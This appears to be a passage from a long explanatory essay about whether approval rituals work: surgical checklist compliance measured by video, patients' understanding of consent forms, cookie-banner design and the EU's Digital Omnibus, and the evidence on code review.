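The figures from Ontario's hospitals might have been the same even if their teams had skipped half the checklist. Some hospitals now record video and sound from the operating theatre, along with the patient's vital signs, using a system called the OR Black Box.

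*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared the records of 45 Danish operations with video of them. According to the records, 89% of checklist items were completed, but according to the video, only 47% were. The gap varied widely between items, including those for the time-out.

| Time-out item | Recorded as done | Said aloud during the time-out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 100% | 100% |
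| Which operation | 100% | 100% |
| Surgical site | 100% | 76% |
| Surgeon's expected difficulties | 91% | 69% |
| Anaesthetist's expected difficulties | 89% | 22% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Sterile surgical field | 89% | 0% |
| Patient's position | 96% | 0% |

The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right point in the operation, so the 47% understates the share of checks that staff carried out. For example, staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. They also checked the pulse oximeter without mentioning it. A silent check still protects the patient from a broken oximeter, but it doesn't give anyone else a chance to notice a mistake.

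Half of the time-outs took 42 seconds or less. The items were ticked on a computer screen, and only the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, could tick them. A nurse who had seen a colleague check something might reasonably tick it without asking. In that case, the record would be a fair account of what staff had checked but not of what they had discussed.

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same gap in Belgium. The study covered 212 endovascular procedures, in which surgeons work from inside the blood vessels, at one centre between May 2021 and December 2022. Teams started a time-out in 88% of the procedures. On average, they reported completing 95.5% of its items, but video showed that they completed 46.8%. The patient's name was the main exception to this gap.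 More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out, and less thorough when they did.

The Belgian teams used a paper form for 70 procedures and an electronic one for 142. Turley and Brindle (2026) report in *Mining the Gap* that teams with the electronic form completed fewer items, but raters saw no significant difference in communication or engagement. They found this reassuring, having worried that a screen would draw attention away from colleagues. The study was observational, so the form may not have caused the lower completion. By contrast, PSNet summarises a 2023 article in which teams completed an electronic checklist on a personal device 100% of the time, compared with 27% for the paper version. The two findings may not conflict, since a completed form may show only that somebody filled in every box.

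Observers in the room have seen much the same thing without cameras. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covered 294 operations in Britain. Hospital audits had put checklist use at 95%, but observers heard teams share all the required information in only 55% of cases. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, reports that comparison and describes a similar exercise in ten Colorado hospitals. Over 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey had said they used the checklist. Staff who were not involved in the procedures then discreetly watched 854 operations.

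The Colorado teams confirmed the patient and the procedure at least 95% of the time, but they discussed expected blood loss in 19% of operations and introduced themselves in 30%. Some omissions may have been sensible, since people who work together every day already know each other's names, and a surgeon may have little to say about blood loss before a routine hernia repair. Still, in 9% of the observations, most of the team was not paying attention.

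Teams also seem to lose interest in the checklist once the operation is over. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* reports that teams held a time-out in 98.4% of 7,243 recorded operations at seven North American centres, but a debrief in 62.3%.

The records plainly did not match the work, as the idea of decoupling would predict. But these studies counted checklist items rather than the faults that teams caught, and Biffl and colleagues noted that existing research did not show how often a checklist catches an error. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* provides a little evidence. Observers at one hospital saw teams stop ten time-outs over a safety concern, even though most time-outs lasted under a minute. Those teams in effect refused to proceed, so the pause was not always a ceremony. But nobody can calculate a catch rate without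 knowing how many faults the other time-outs missed. The hospital reported no operations on the wrong person or site during the study, but such mistakes are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the time-outs prevented them.

### What separated use from ticking

Researchers and surgeons often credit training, leadership by the surgeon, local adaptation and speaking aloud with getting teams to use the checklist. None of the studies here randomly assigned teams to have one of these and not the others. The Norwegian trial tested the introduction of the checklist, so its randomisation can't show which way of using it works best.

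Training has the strongest support, because the Veterans Affairs study had a comparison group and deaths fell further the longer a hospital took part. South Carolina's results also support training, but hospitals there chose whether to join. Feedback may also help. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes 136 operations observed over two years at a university hospital in Graz, Austria, where each team received a few minutes of feedback. The share of audit days with a very good time-out rose from 33% to 59%, but there were so few audit days that this could be chance.

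The evidence for surgeon leadership is observational. Besides the Belgian finding on experienced surgeons, Biffl and colleagues found that nurse-led items were equally reliable in every surgical specialty, while many surgeon-led items varied. A senior surgeon who skips the time-out may signal to everyone else that it doesn't matter, or experienced surgeons may take on different cases and work with people they know well. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning some surgeons to lead the checklist themselves.

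Local adaptation has the least evidence behind it. Leape recommended it, and many of the Veterans Affairs hospitals wrote their own lists for particular specialties, but that was one part of a large programme. The Danish hospital had also adapted its list, which had 28 items, and staff left about half of them unsaid. In Ontario the type of checklist made little difference to the results, but only nine hospitals are known to have used a customised one, which is too few to show much.

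The effect of speaking the checks aloud is harder to assess because the video studies count it as part of using the checklist. There is good reason to expect it to help, since colleagues can contradict an answer they hear. To find out how much it adds, researchers would have to compare spoken checks with silent ones. Speaking is unlikely to be enough if nobody acts on what they hear. Observers in Graz saw one team carry on with its time-out after someone had mentioned a mismatch over the surgical site.

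## Do people understand the consent forms they sign?

People who sign a medical consent form usually understand only part of what they agreed to. About three in four participants in clinical trials know that they can leave at any time, but little more than half can name a single risk. In the largest trial of shorter forms, people given the short version understood no more than those given the long one. Asking patients to explain the plan in their own words seems to help more than shortening the form.

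### The conversation and the form

Consent to an operation should come out of a conversation. The surgeon explains the diagnosis, the operation, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and what would happen without treatment. The patient asks questions and decides, and the form records that this took place. But the signature looks the same whether the patient signed after a careful discussion or after almost none.

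Hospitals have good reasons to put more effort into getting the signature than into the conversation with the patient. An operation can go ahead after a poor conversation but not without a signature, and a signed form is much easier to produce in court than evidence of a conversation from years ago. In HealthDay's *Consent Forms Deemed Too Dense to Inform*, the researcher Michael Paasche-Orlow says research institutions hope their forms will protect them from liability. He adds that judges have sometimes sided with people who said they hadn't understood what they signed, so a confusing form may not protect the institution.

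Many consent forms are a poor substitute for a conversation. Temple Health's *Evidence Review*, a summary of research on consent, cites a finding that only 26% of 540 forms from 157 hospitals covered the nature of the procedure, its risks, its benefits and the alternatives. In another collection of 616 American forms, 461 required a reading level above high school. The researchers who assessed readability estimated that 3% to 20% of American adults could understand most consent forms, according to the trade-press report *True consent*.

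Time pressure can also limit what patients are told. In *Anaesthetists' and surgeons' attitudes towards informed consent in the UK*, 24% of anaesthetists and 8% of surgeons agreed that their workload affected how much they told patients. Doctors may not like to admit this, so the true shares could be higher. Research staff surveyed for *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* also named time constraints as a barrier, along with long and complex forms.

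The conversations often fail to fully inform patients, too. Temple Health describes a 1999 study in which Braddock and colleagues analysed recordings of 1,057 consultations and judged only 9% of the decisions to be completely informed. By less demanding criteria, the figure was 20% to 38%.

### Consent to treatment

In interviews that Lavelle-Jones and colleagues published in 1993, 69% of 250 patients having chest, abdominal or vascular surgery said they hadn't read the consent form before signing it. Writers on consent often repeat the figure as if it described surgical patients in general. We can't infer from it how many surgical patients read their forms today, or how much those 250 had already learned from their surgeons.

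In a recent Polish trial, *Impact of video-based incentive on patient willingness*, 53 patients received a consent form before minimally invasive surgery without any special encouragement to read it. Eighteen read all of it, and the other 35 (66%) read some or none. Patients in poorer general health, who face more risk from surgery, seemed less likely to read the whole form (10 of 42, compared with 8 of the 11 in the best health), although these numbers are small.

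For *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?* (2019), Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues interviewed patients at nine Italian hospitals in the week after their operations. Staff had given the consent form to 84.5% of them, and all of those patients had signed it, either themselves or through a delegate. Anyone who refused would not have had the operation and so would not have been in the study, which makes the 100% signing rate less worrying. A survey of 732 women who had consented to surgery is more worrying, because 30% did not think they had a choice about signing and 88% saw the form as just another piece of paper.

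How much surgical patients understand depends heavily on what they are asked. According to Temple Health, 82% of 102 colonoscopy patients in one survey understood everything they were told. In another study, 18% of 55 men who had prostate surgery could not recall that it often causes retrograde ejaculation (semen entering the bladder), even though the consent process had stressed this. Most research on consent cannot easily distinguish patients who never understood a risk from those who forgot it after the operation.

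### Consent to research

Volunteers for a clinical trial have more to understand than patients receiving ordinary treatment. They need to know that the trial exists to produce knowledge, that their treatment may be assigned at random, and that some of them may receive a placebo.

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what participants or their guardians understood.

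| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Tam and colleagues found no sign that understanding had improved over 30 years. The averages combine studies with very different results. Researchers tested people anywhere from immediately after consent to several years later, so some of the apparent lack of understanding is forgetting.

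An updated version of this analysis should not be used, because the journal retracted it in June 2025. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported new averages from 117 studies. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2025) cites possible manipulation of the publication process, which it says casts doubt on the validity of the results.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that had tested participants with a published questionnaire. They concluded that understanding was low, especially of risks, placebos and randomisation. At least ten of the 14 studies were also in the 2015 review, so this does not independently confirm the earlier result. The newer review is more useful for showing how much results vary. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in an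 Argentine study to 96% in one group of an American study. In Mali, 85% of urban participants in a malaria vaccine study knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21% of rural participants did.

One much-quoted figure has changed its meaning as it was repeated. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska write that, according to an earlier review by Falagas and colleagues, only 50% of participants properly understood all the components of consent. But that review, *Informed consent*, counted studies rather than people. It found adequate understanding of randomisation, for instance, in 4 of 8 studies, which doesn't mean that half of the participants understood everything.

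Failure to read the form explains less here than it might in surgery. CancerNetwork's *simplified forms can reduce anxiety and increase patient satisfaction* reports that 84% of American cancer-trial patients in a survey said they had read the form carefully. Yet 74% did not recognise that their treatment was non-standard, and 70% that it was unproven. Most considered themselves well informed. Among the Argentine participants, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. Asking patients whether they have understood is therefore a weak check.

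The tests of understanding also have weaknesses. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) examined 148 studies and found good evidence of reliability and validity for only three measures of understanding, which did not include the most widely used questionnaire. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general finding that many people sign without understanding important points.

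### What happens when the form gets shorter

*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a shorter form helps people understand what they sign. The study was part of START, an international trial of whether people with HIV should begin drug treatment early or wait. The researchers randomly assigned 77 clinics to a standard form of 5,927 words and another 77 to a concise one of 1,821 words, which take about 25 and 8 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Right after signing, 4,229 participants completed a questionnaire.

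The main question was how the researchers would decide who began treatment early. The correct answer, a random method like flipping a coin, was chosen by 80.2% of participants given the concise form and 82.0% of those given the standard one. After adjusting for differences between clinics, the share answering correctly was 0.75 percentage points higher with the concise form (95% confidence interval −3.8 to 5.2). The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in total scores on the 16 comprehension questions.

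This is a good reason to use the shorter form, which saved everyone time and had no measurable downside. In the earlier model of what looking is worth to a signer, the shorter form reduced the effort of examining the request without making the examination more revealing.

Participants may also have learned most of what they knew about the study from talking with staff. Nearly half the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the study, so participants could have learned about randomisation that way whichever form they got. START can't show how much a short form would help someone who has only the text, as website visitors usually do when asked to accept tracking.

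The concise form also wasn't much easier to read, with a reading level of grade 9.2 against 10.3 for the standard one. Even a very short form can be hard to read. *True consent* describes one of only 82 words that required a twelfth-grade reading level. Much simpler language might help more. Shukla and colleagues (2012) gave some cataract patients an information sheet at second-grade level in addition to the usual discussion. These patients averaged 10.8 out of 12 on a test, compared with 7.7 for patients who had only the discussion. A sheet at eighth-grade level produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. The study had only 100 patients across four groups and a high risk of bias, so it justifies a larger trial but is weaker evidence than START.

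More specific information can also help. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* describes a British project that supplemented the general consent form with one written for the particular operation. Understanding among knee-replacement patients was 82% with the extra form and 58% without it. But the project was not randomised, and a randomised trial of a specific form for prostate surgery found little overall difference.

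### Asking patients to explain it back

In repeat-back, also called teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to explain in their own words what they have just heard. The doctor then corrects any mistakes and may ask again. Test-with-feedback is similar but uses a short quiz.

The US Veterans Health Administration tested repeat-back at seven medical centres in a randomised trial, *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010). Repeat-back improved patients' comprehension, according to ScienceBlog's *study finds patients benefit from thorough discussion of recommended operations* (2010). Patients also understood more when discussions lasted longer, up to 30 minutes. The trial supports using repeat-back, but the improvement may be small, and some of it could come from the extra time that repeating takes.

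Teaching patients a second time may help them understand much more. In a study of 204 elderly patients, only 28% answered every comprehension question correctly at first, but 80% answered correctly after another round of teaching, Temple Health reports. The study had no comparison group, however, and people often do better on questions they have already seen. That objection is weaker when the knowledge lasts. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a trial in which patients awaiting spinal surgery took a knowledge test, received feedback, and still did better on the test six months after the operation.

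In controlled trials published from 2008 to 2018, interactive methods improved understanding of medical procedures more often than written materials or audiovisual aids did. Understanding improved significantly in 6 of 14 tests of written materials, 15 of 27 tests of videos and other audiovisual aids, 11 of 13 tests of interactive computer programs, and all three tests of a discussion with teach-back or feedback. Three tests is a small number, and these counts don't measure how large the improvements were. Nearly half of the studies also had a high risk of bias.

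*Interventions to promote informed consent* (2013) is the best guide to the size of the effect. This review by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, covered 65 randomised trials and pooled written, audiovisual and other aids. Patients who received extra help scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge immediately afterwards than those who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient with help did better than about 70% of patients without it. Consultations were an average of 1.66 minutes longer in the trials that reported this in a comparable way. The results varied too much for the reviewers to say which kind of help was best, so the case for repeat-back over a good leaflet rests on the smaller set of trials.

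Asking patients to explain an operation could succeed where shortening the form doesn't, for several reasons. A patient can sign a form of any length without thinking about it, but would struggle to explain an operation without having followed what the doctor said. The patient's answer also shows the doctor exactly what the patient has misunderstood. Psychologists have also found that people remember material better after recalling it than after rereading it. The trials don't separate these effects. Researchers would have to compare patients who repeat the information and are corrected with patients who repeat it and aren't, giving both groups the same amount of time.

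Doctors have been slow to adopt teach-back. In a 2021 survey of trainee doctors in internal medicine, only 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. Teach-back takes longer than getting a signature, and a hospital that made it compulsory would probably record it with a tick. Experience with surgical checklists suggests that some of those ticks would not mean much.

### Is required disclosure worth having?

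In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that better forms won't solve the problem. They think mandatory disclosure fails by its nature, whether the decision is about surgery or a mortgage. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, the doctor or company has to supply it, and the recipient has to read it, understand it and use it well. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work for about 33% of people.

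Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simplifying disclosures can make them effective, because the decisions themselves are complicated, people face far too many disclosures to study them all, and many would rather have advice than information. They think lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government little.

Some of the medical evidence supports them. Participants' understanding in clinical trials did not improve over three decades, and a much shorter form didn't improve it in the START trial. In surveys of cancer patients in Manitoba, Canada, 57% to 59% preferred to let other people make some or all of their medical decisions. Of the American cancer-trial patients, 73% called the form an important source of information, but only 37% found it important to their decision.

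But the gains in the Cochrane review count against the idea that patients can't learn what they need to know. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could answer that knowing more doesn't always mean deciding better. The trials do little to settle that, since the Cochrane reviewers found little data on whether better-informed patients made different choices about having the procedure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest against the form alone, which is also the part of consent that a law can most easily require.

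In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill offer a different defence of consent, as a waiver of rights. Cutting somebody open is normally a serious wrong, but a patient who consents waives the right not to be cut, for a particular operation and surgeon. They argue that consent protects people from force and deception, and can do so even if the patient doesn't learn everything about the operation. She needs honest and relevant information that she can follow, the chance to ask for more, and the freedom to refuse. Someone who has forgotten half the risks on a form may still have given valid consent.

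This seems a more reasonable standard than understanding everything, and it explains why abolishing consent would be a mistake even if nobody read the forms. But patients can't use a freedom to refuse that they don't know they have. About a quarter of trial participants did not understand that they could withdraw, and nearly a third of the women surveyed about their surgery thought they had no choice about signing. For them, consent had failed even as a protection against pressure. Before a patient signs, a doctor could ask what she thinks will happen if she says no.

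## What happens when consent is requested on every website?

The design of a website's request to track visitors heavily affects whether they agree. On one German shopping site, ticking the boxes in advance raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55% among visitors who gave a clear yes or no. Asking the same question on every site also wastes a lot of time, though nobody has yet shown how much it reduces people's attention.

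Cookie banners differ from medical consent forms because the site's owner often earns more from advertising when the visitor accepts. The owner also writes the question and chooses what happens if the visitor ignores it.

### Why most sites have a banner

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep people logged in or remember a shopping basket, while others let advertisers track people from site to site. Since 2009, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that isn't strictly necessary for the service. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a higher standard for that consent. Consent must be freely given, specific to a purpose, informed, unambiguous and shown by a clear action. Pre-ticked boxes don't count, and withdrawing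 consent must be as easy as giving it.

Websites need people's consent to track them, and most ask for it with a pop-up. A site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't need a banner. Browsers had offered a "Do Not Track" signal, but websites were free to ignore it. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that 62.1% of 6,579 popular European websites displayed a notice after the GDPR took effect, up from 46.1% in January 2018.

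Few of these notices offered much choice. Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 of them from August 2018 and found that 68% showed only a button to confirm, while 28% had no options. Only 3.2% showed "accept" and "decline" together. More than half used deceptive design, meaning an interface built to steer people towards the choice the website's owner prefers.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) checked 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common off-the-shelf consent systems. To meet the paper's three minimum legal conditions, a site had to require a clear action to consent, make refusing everything as easy as accepting everything, and leave all optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for refusing everything, and 16.8% treated visiting the site as consent. The share of lawful banners may be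 lower still, because the study used a program, which can't check whether the explanations are adequate.

Reading those explanations would take far longer than most visits to a website. Sites that listed the outside companies involved named a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, which would take half an hour to read. The earlier model of what looking is worth to a signer implies that a visitor with little to lose from one more tracker would do better to click without reading.

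### How much the design changes the answer

Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on the German site between November 2018 and March 2019, with 82,890 visitors in all. They first varied the position of the notice. When it was a box at the bottom left, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar across the top. Changing the wording, which they tested last, made little difference.

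The second experiment tested the choices themselves by showing nine versions of the notice to about 36,000 people. One version listed four optional categories of cookie, each with a box. Among visitors who accepted or refused everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% when they started ticked.

The site assigned visitors to the versions in rotation, so different views on privacy can't plausibly explain the gap. Effort may explain part of it, since accepting everything took four extra clicks when the boxes were empty. But most visitors evidently submitted whatever the form already contained, which makes their approval close to ceremonial. The percentages also exclude the many people who ignored the notice. With them included, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users who saw pre-ticked boxes accepted everything.

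One shopping site may be unusual, so the researchers compared their results with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. The pattern was the same, with acceptance at 5.6% when the boxes started empty and 98.8% when they were already ticked. This comparison was not randomised, because the sites chose their own designs.

Hiding the refusal button also has a large effect on consent. Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them eight designs of consent pop-up, four times each, as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page raised consent by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website and by 23 when it didn't. Participants stayed on the pop-up's first page in 93% of cases. They were mostly young and recruited largely through a computer science department's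 mailing list, so they probably understood these notices better than most people do.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a larger test with 563 American users. Their browser extension randomly chose one of six banners each time a participant reached a new site, and passed the answer on to the site where it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

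During ordinary browsing, when the banner hid no options, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time, rejected them all 14% of the time, and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. Hiding the reject button cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds, but raised acceptance by only 5.4 points. On the assigned websites, rejections fell by 17.8 points and acceptance rose by 8.3.

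These increases in acceptance are much smaller than the one Nouwens and colleagues found, probably for two reasons. Participants in the Nouwens study rejected cookies more often, so a missing button affected more of them. The later banner also had an X in the corner, which let people who couldn't find the reject button close the banner without accepting.

Changing the order or colour of the buttons affected acceptance much less. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 percentage points during ordinary browsing, and greying out the other options had no detectable effect.

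### Do people mean yes?

Most participants accepted tracking even when refusing was just as easy, so deceptive design can't be the only reason people agree to it. In the exit survey, the most common reason for accepting was trust in the site (38.6%), followed by convenience (21.9%) and making the site work properly (17.6%).

Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the study at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked whether people accept because they fear losing something if they refuse. The German survey partly supports this idea. Of 94 people who said what they thought clicking "decline" would do, 28 expected the site to shut them out and 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Very few visitors took the survey, so these shares may not be typical. Still, someone who wrongly believes that refusing means losing access isn't choosing freely.

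Who designs the request may also matter. On iPhones, Apple writes the prompt that asks whether an app may track its user, and the wording discourages acceptance. Farronato and colleagues cite a consent rate of about 44% for these prompts, compared with 61% in their own study. They suspect that people also consider some phone data, such as location, more sensitive, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

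Closing the banner is an even less reliable sign of what people want. In the American study, 52.2% of participants thought it meant refusing cookies and 21.7% thought it meant accepting them. US websites normally treat closing the banner as acceptance, which means many people who thought they had refused tracking had allowed it.

### Repetition and deceptive design

People often blame the number of banners for careless clicking. In the German survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked a notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 said they clicked out of habit. Participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues also complained of fatigue. These reports make habituation plausible, but we can't tell from them how much of the effect comes from habituation and how much from the design of the banners.

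Farronato and colleagues tested whether seeing consent banners more often changes how people respond to them. They randomly assigned participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or once every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited, and the second on 30%. The acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher in the first group, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The rates of rejecting and closing banners didn't differ detectably either.

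People did close more banners as the week went on, by nearly two percentage points a day. But time was not randomised, and the researchers think participants were probably losing interest in the study.

The experiments therefore provide much better evidence about the effect of deceptive design than about the effect of repetition. Both groups in the frequency test saw plenty of banners, and a week is too short to reproduce years of browsing in Europe. The test also recorded only what people chose, so it couldn't distinguish those who accepted after thinking from those who accepted by reflex. A better test would run for months and occasionally show a banner asking for something most people would refuse. If people who had seen more banners accepted that request more often, repetition would be the likely cause.

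Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner while browsing and visited 53 different sites a week. If every site had a banner, the banners would take about six and a half minutes a week, time worth roughly $4 at the average US wage.

### Why one choice did better than improved banners

Farronato and colleagues used their results to model how much people would gain from different rules. They sorted users into three types, including the 18% they called "rejectors", who strongly disliked tracking. For each type, the model combines how much users like or dislike tracking with the time they spend answering consent requests, which the researchers priced using participants' incomes.

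| Rule | Average user, $ a week | Rejectors, $ a week |
|---|---|---|
| Usual US banner: reject button hidden, closing means yes | 2.03 | −2.63 |
| EU-style banner: nothing hidden, closing means no | 2.58 | 0.91 |
| Nothing hidden, closing means yes | 2.65 | −0.12 |
| The same, and users know what closing means | 2.89 | 0.60 |
| Browser accepts everything for everyone | 5.81 | 0.37 |
| Browser rejects everything for everyone | 4.98 | 5.03 |
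| Each user makes one choice in the browser | 6.63 | 5.03 |

The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows are meaningful. Showing all the options was worth about $0.60 a week more to the average user than the usual US banner, and correcting mistaken beliefs added about $0.25. Replacing the banners with a single choice in the browser added another $3.74. Users could no longer treat sites differently, but in the model the time they saved outweighed this loss, even for those who liked to vary their answers.

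Saving time matters so much in this model that a browser that accepted everything without asking left the average user about $2.90 a week better off than the best banner did. Rejectors would be worse off than with an EU-style banner, so the average is a poor guide to a rule meant to protect people who don't want tracking. But these people also did best when they could choose once for themselves.

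The estimated time saving is probably too high, because in the model, people answer a banner on all 53 sites every week, whereas a real site can remember their answer. But the researchers calculate that banners would take as little time as a single browser choice only if each took 0.64 seconds. By the same arithmetic, the single choice should still save time if people had to answer a banner on more than about 9% of the sites they visited.

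No participant used a browser-level choice during the experiment, so this result is a prediction. It also assumes that the browser's own question is free of deceptive design and that websites obey the answer. Jin doubts that websites would obey, because they could identify people by their devices' characteristics (fingerprinting) or show new pop-ups, as happened after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. In the exit survey, 62.4% of participants preferred a tool that would answer banners for them, and 13.4% preferred to answer site by site.

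### The EU's unfinished reform

The European Commission proposed something close to this in November 2025, in a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have had to obey a machine-readable signal from the visitor's browser. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved to delete this requirement in June 2026 after intensive lobbying, according to Dachwitz (2026) in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and left the signal out, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

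Under the Council's text, a site would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again. Without a limit, a site could remember who accepted and keep asking those who refused until some gave in. The wait would limit a site to about three requests a year. The text also lists six purposes that need no consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page's content. These exemptions should remove the banner from some sites.

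Neither change would remove the first consent request on each new site that wants to track people. If the American estimates apply in Europe, the Council has kept the smaller improvements and dropped the largest one.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb, reports that members of Parliament have proposed over 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules. Parliament could still try to restore the browser signal.

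### Is one general choice specific enough?

There is a serious legal objection to choosing once. The GDPR requires consent to a particular purpose from someone who knows who will use the data. A person who tells their browser to accept everything can't know which companies they will meet next year or what those companies will want. (Standing rules that approve an AI agent's actions in advance raise a similar problem.)

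Banners rarely produce specific consent either. Only 17 of the 1,280 answers that Nouwens and colleagues recorded (1.3%) gave consent to a particular selection of purposes or companies. In the later American study, 3% of answers to the neutral banner accepted only some kinds of cookie. Banners therefore do badly by the law's own standard, but the rarity of specific consent doesn't make a blanket yes valid.

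A browser signal could be more detailed than a single yes or no. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that nineteen groups asked the EU to restore the browser-signal proposal, with binding signals specific to each company and purpose. Someone could then allow audience statistics everywhere, refuse advertising everywhere, and make an exception for a newspaper they wanted to support. More options would make the settings harder to understand, but people would have to work through them only once.

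The objection also applies only to saying yes, because the GDPR's definition sets conditions for consent, not for refusal. A person can refuse all tracking without knowing the name of every company involved. A browser could therefore send a general refusal and leave sites to ask for consent only where the user allows it.

Several US states already give legal force to a general refusal. Global Privacy Control, a setting available in Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo, sends each website a request not to sell or share the user's personal information. Farronato and colleagues report that 12 state privacy laws require companies to honor this request, whereas compliance with Do Not Track was voluntary.

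The American signal avoids the problem of blanket consent because it can only communicate a refusal. But companies in the US may generally track people until they object, so the signal does nothing for anyone who hasn't turned it on. Under EU rules, companies should not track people who haven't consented. A binding refusal signal in Europe would keep that protection and spare people who have already decided to refuse from doing so again on every website.

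## Does compulsory code review catch faults?

Code reviewers catch faults, but most of the faults they mention are small, and the best-known studies can't show what share they miss. One study linked careless review to more defects in the released software, but other researchers who used some of the same data could not confirm the link. The evidence for approval by an outside board is weaker still. Organisations that require it deliver software more slowly and don't seem to have fewer failures.

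A code reviewer is much better placed than a website visitor to give a meaningful answer. She has the training to understand the request and the power to reject it, and she may have to fix the code herself if she lets a fault through.

### What the software can enforce

A team of programmers usually keeps the official version of its program in a shared repository. To alter the program, a programmer edits a copy and submits the difference as a proposed change, which colleagues see as a list of added and deleted lines. Merging the change means adding it to the official version.

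McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, describe how code review works in a tool called Gerrit. A change's author uploads it and invites reviewers, or Gerrit appoints people who know that part of the program, or volunteers respond to a message on a mailing list. Reviewers leave comments, and the author answers them or uploads a new version. Each reviewer then scores the change −2, −1, +1 or +2, depending on how confident they are. A score of +2 appears as "Looks good to me, approved". Other people, or automatic testing programs, check that the change works and breaks nothing else.

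The team decides in advance which scores a change needs, such as one positive score from a reviewer and one from a tester. Gerrit merges the change automatically once it has them. This is stricter than a surgical checklist, since a surgeon can still operate when a box is unticked. But Gerrit checks only whether the scores exist, not whether the reviewer read the change, and under some teams' rules the author's own approval was enough.

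A reviewer who barely reads may still provide some protection. According to Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, one reason Google reviews code is to make sure nobody can add arbitrary code to its programs. A programmer who wanted to add harmful code would at least have to risk a colleague looking at it.

### What reviewers comment on

In the formal code inspections that became standard after 1976, a group went through the code line by line in long meetings. Most teams now use a lighter review, in which one or more colleagues read the change on their own screens when they have time.

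Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied the lighter kind of code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among both the managers and the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making the code easier to read.

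Most of the defects were simple slips of logic, such as a wrong condition or a case the author had forgotten. Only five of the 570 comments concerned security. Some interviewees complained that reviewers look for easy mistakes, and described comments on formatting as a way to avoid the work of a proper review. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. A manager who counted comments to check that reviews were real would credit those reviewers for their formatting comments.

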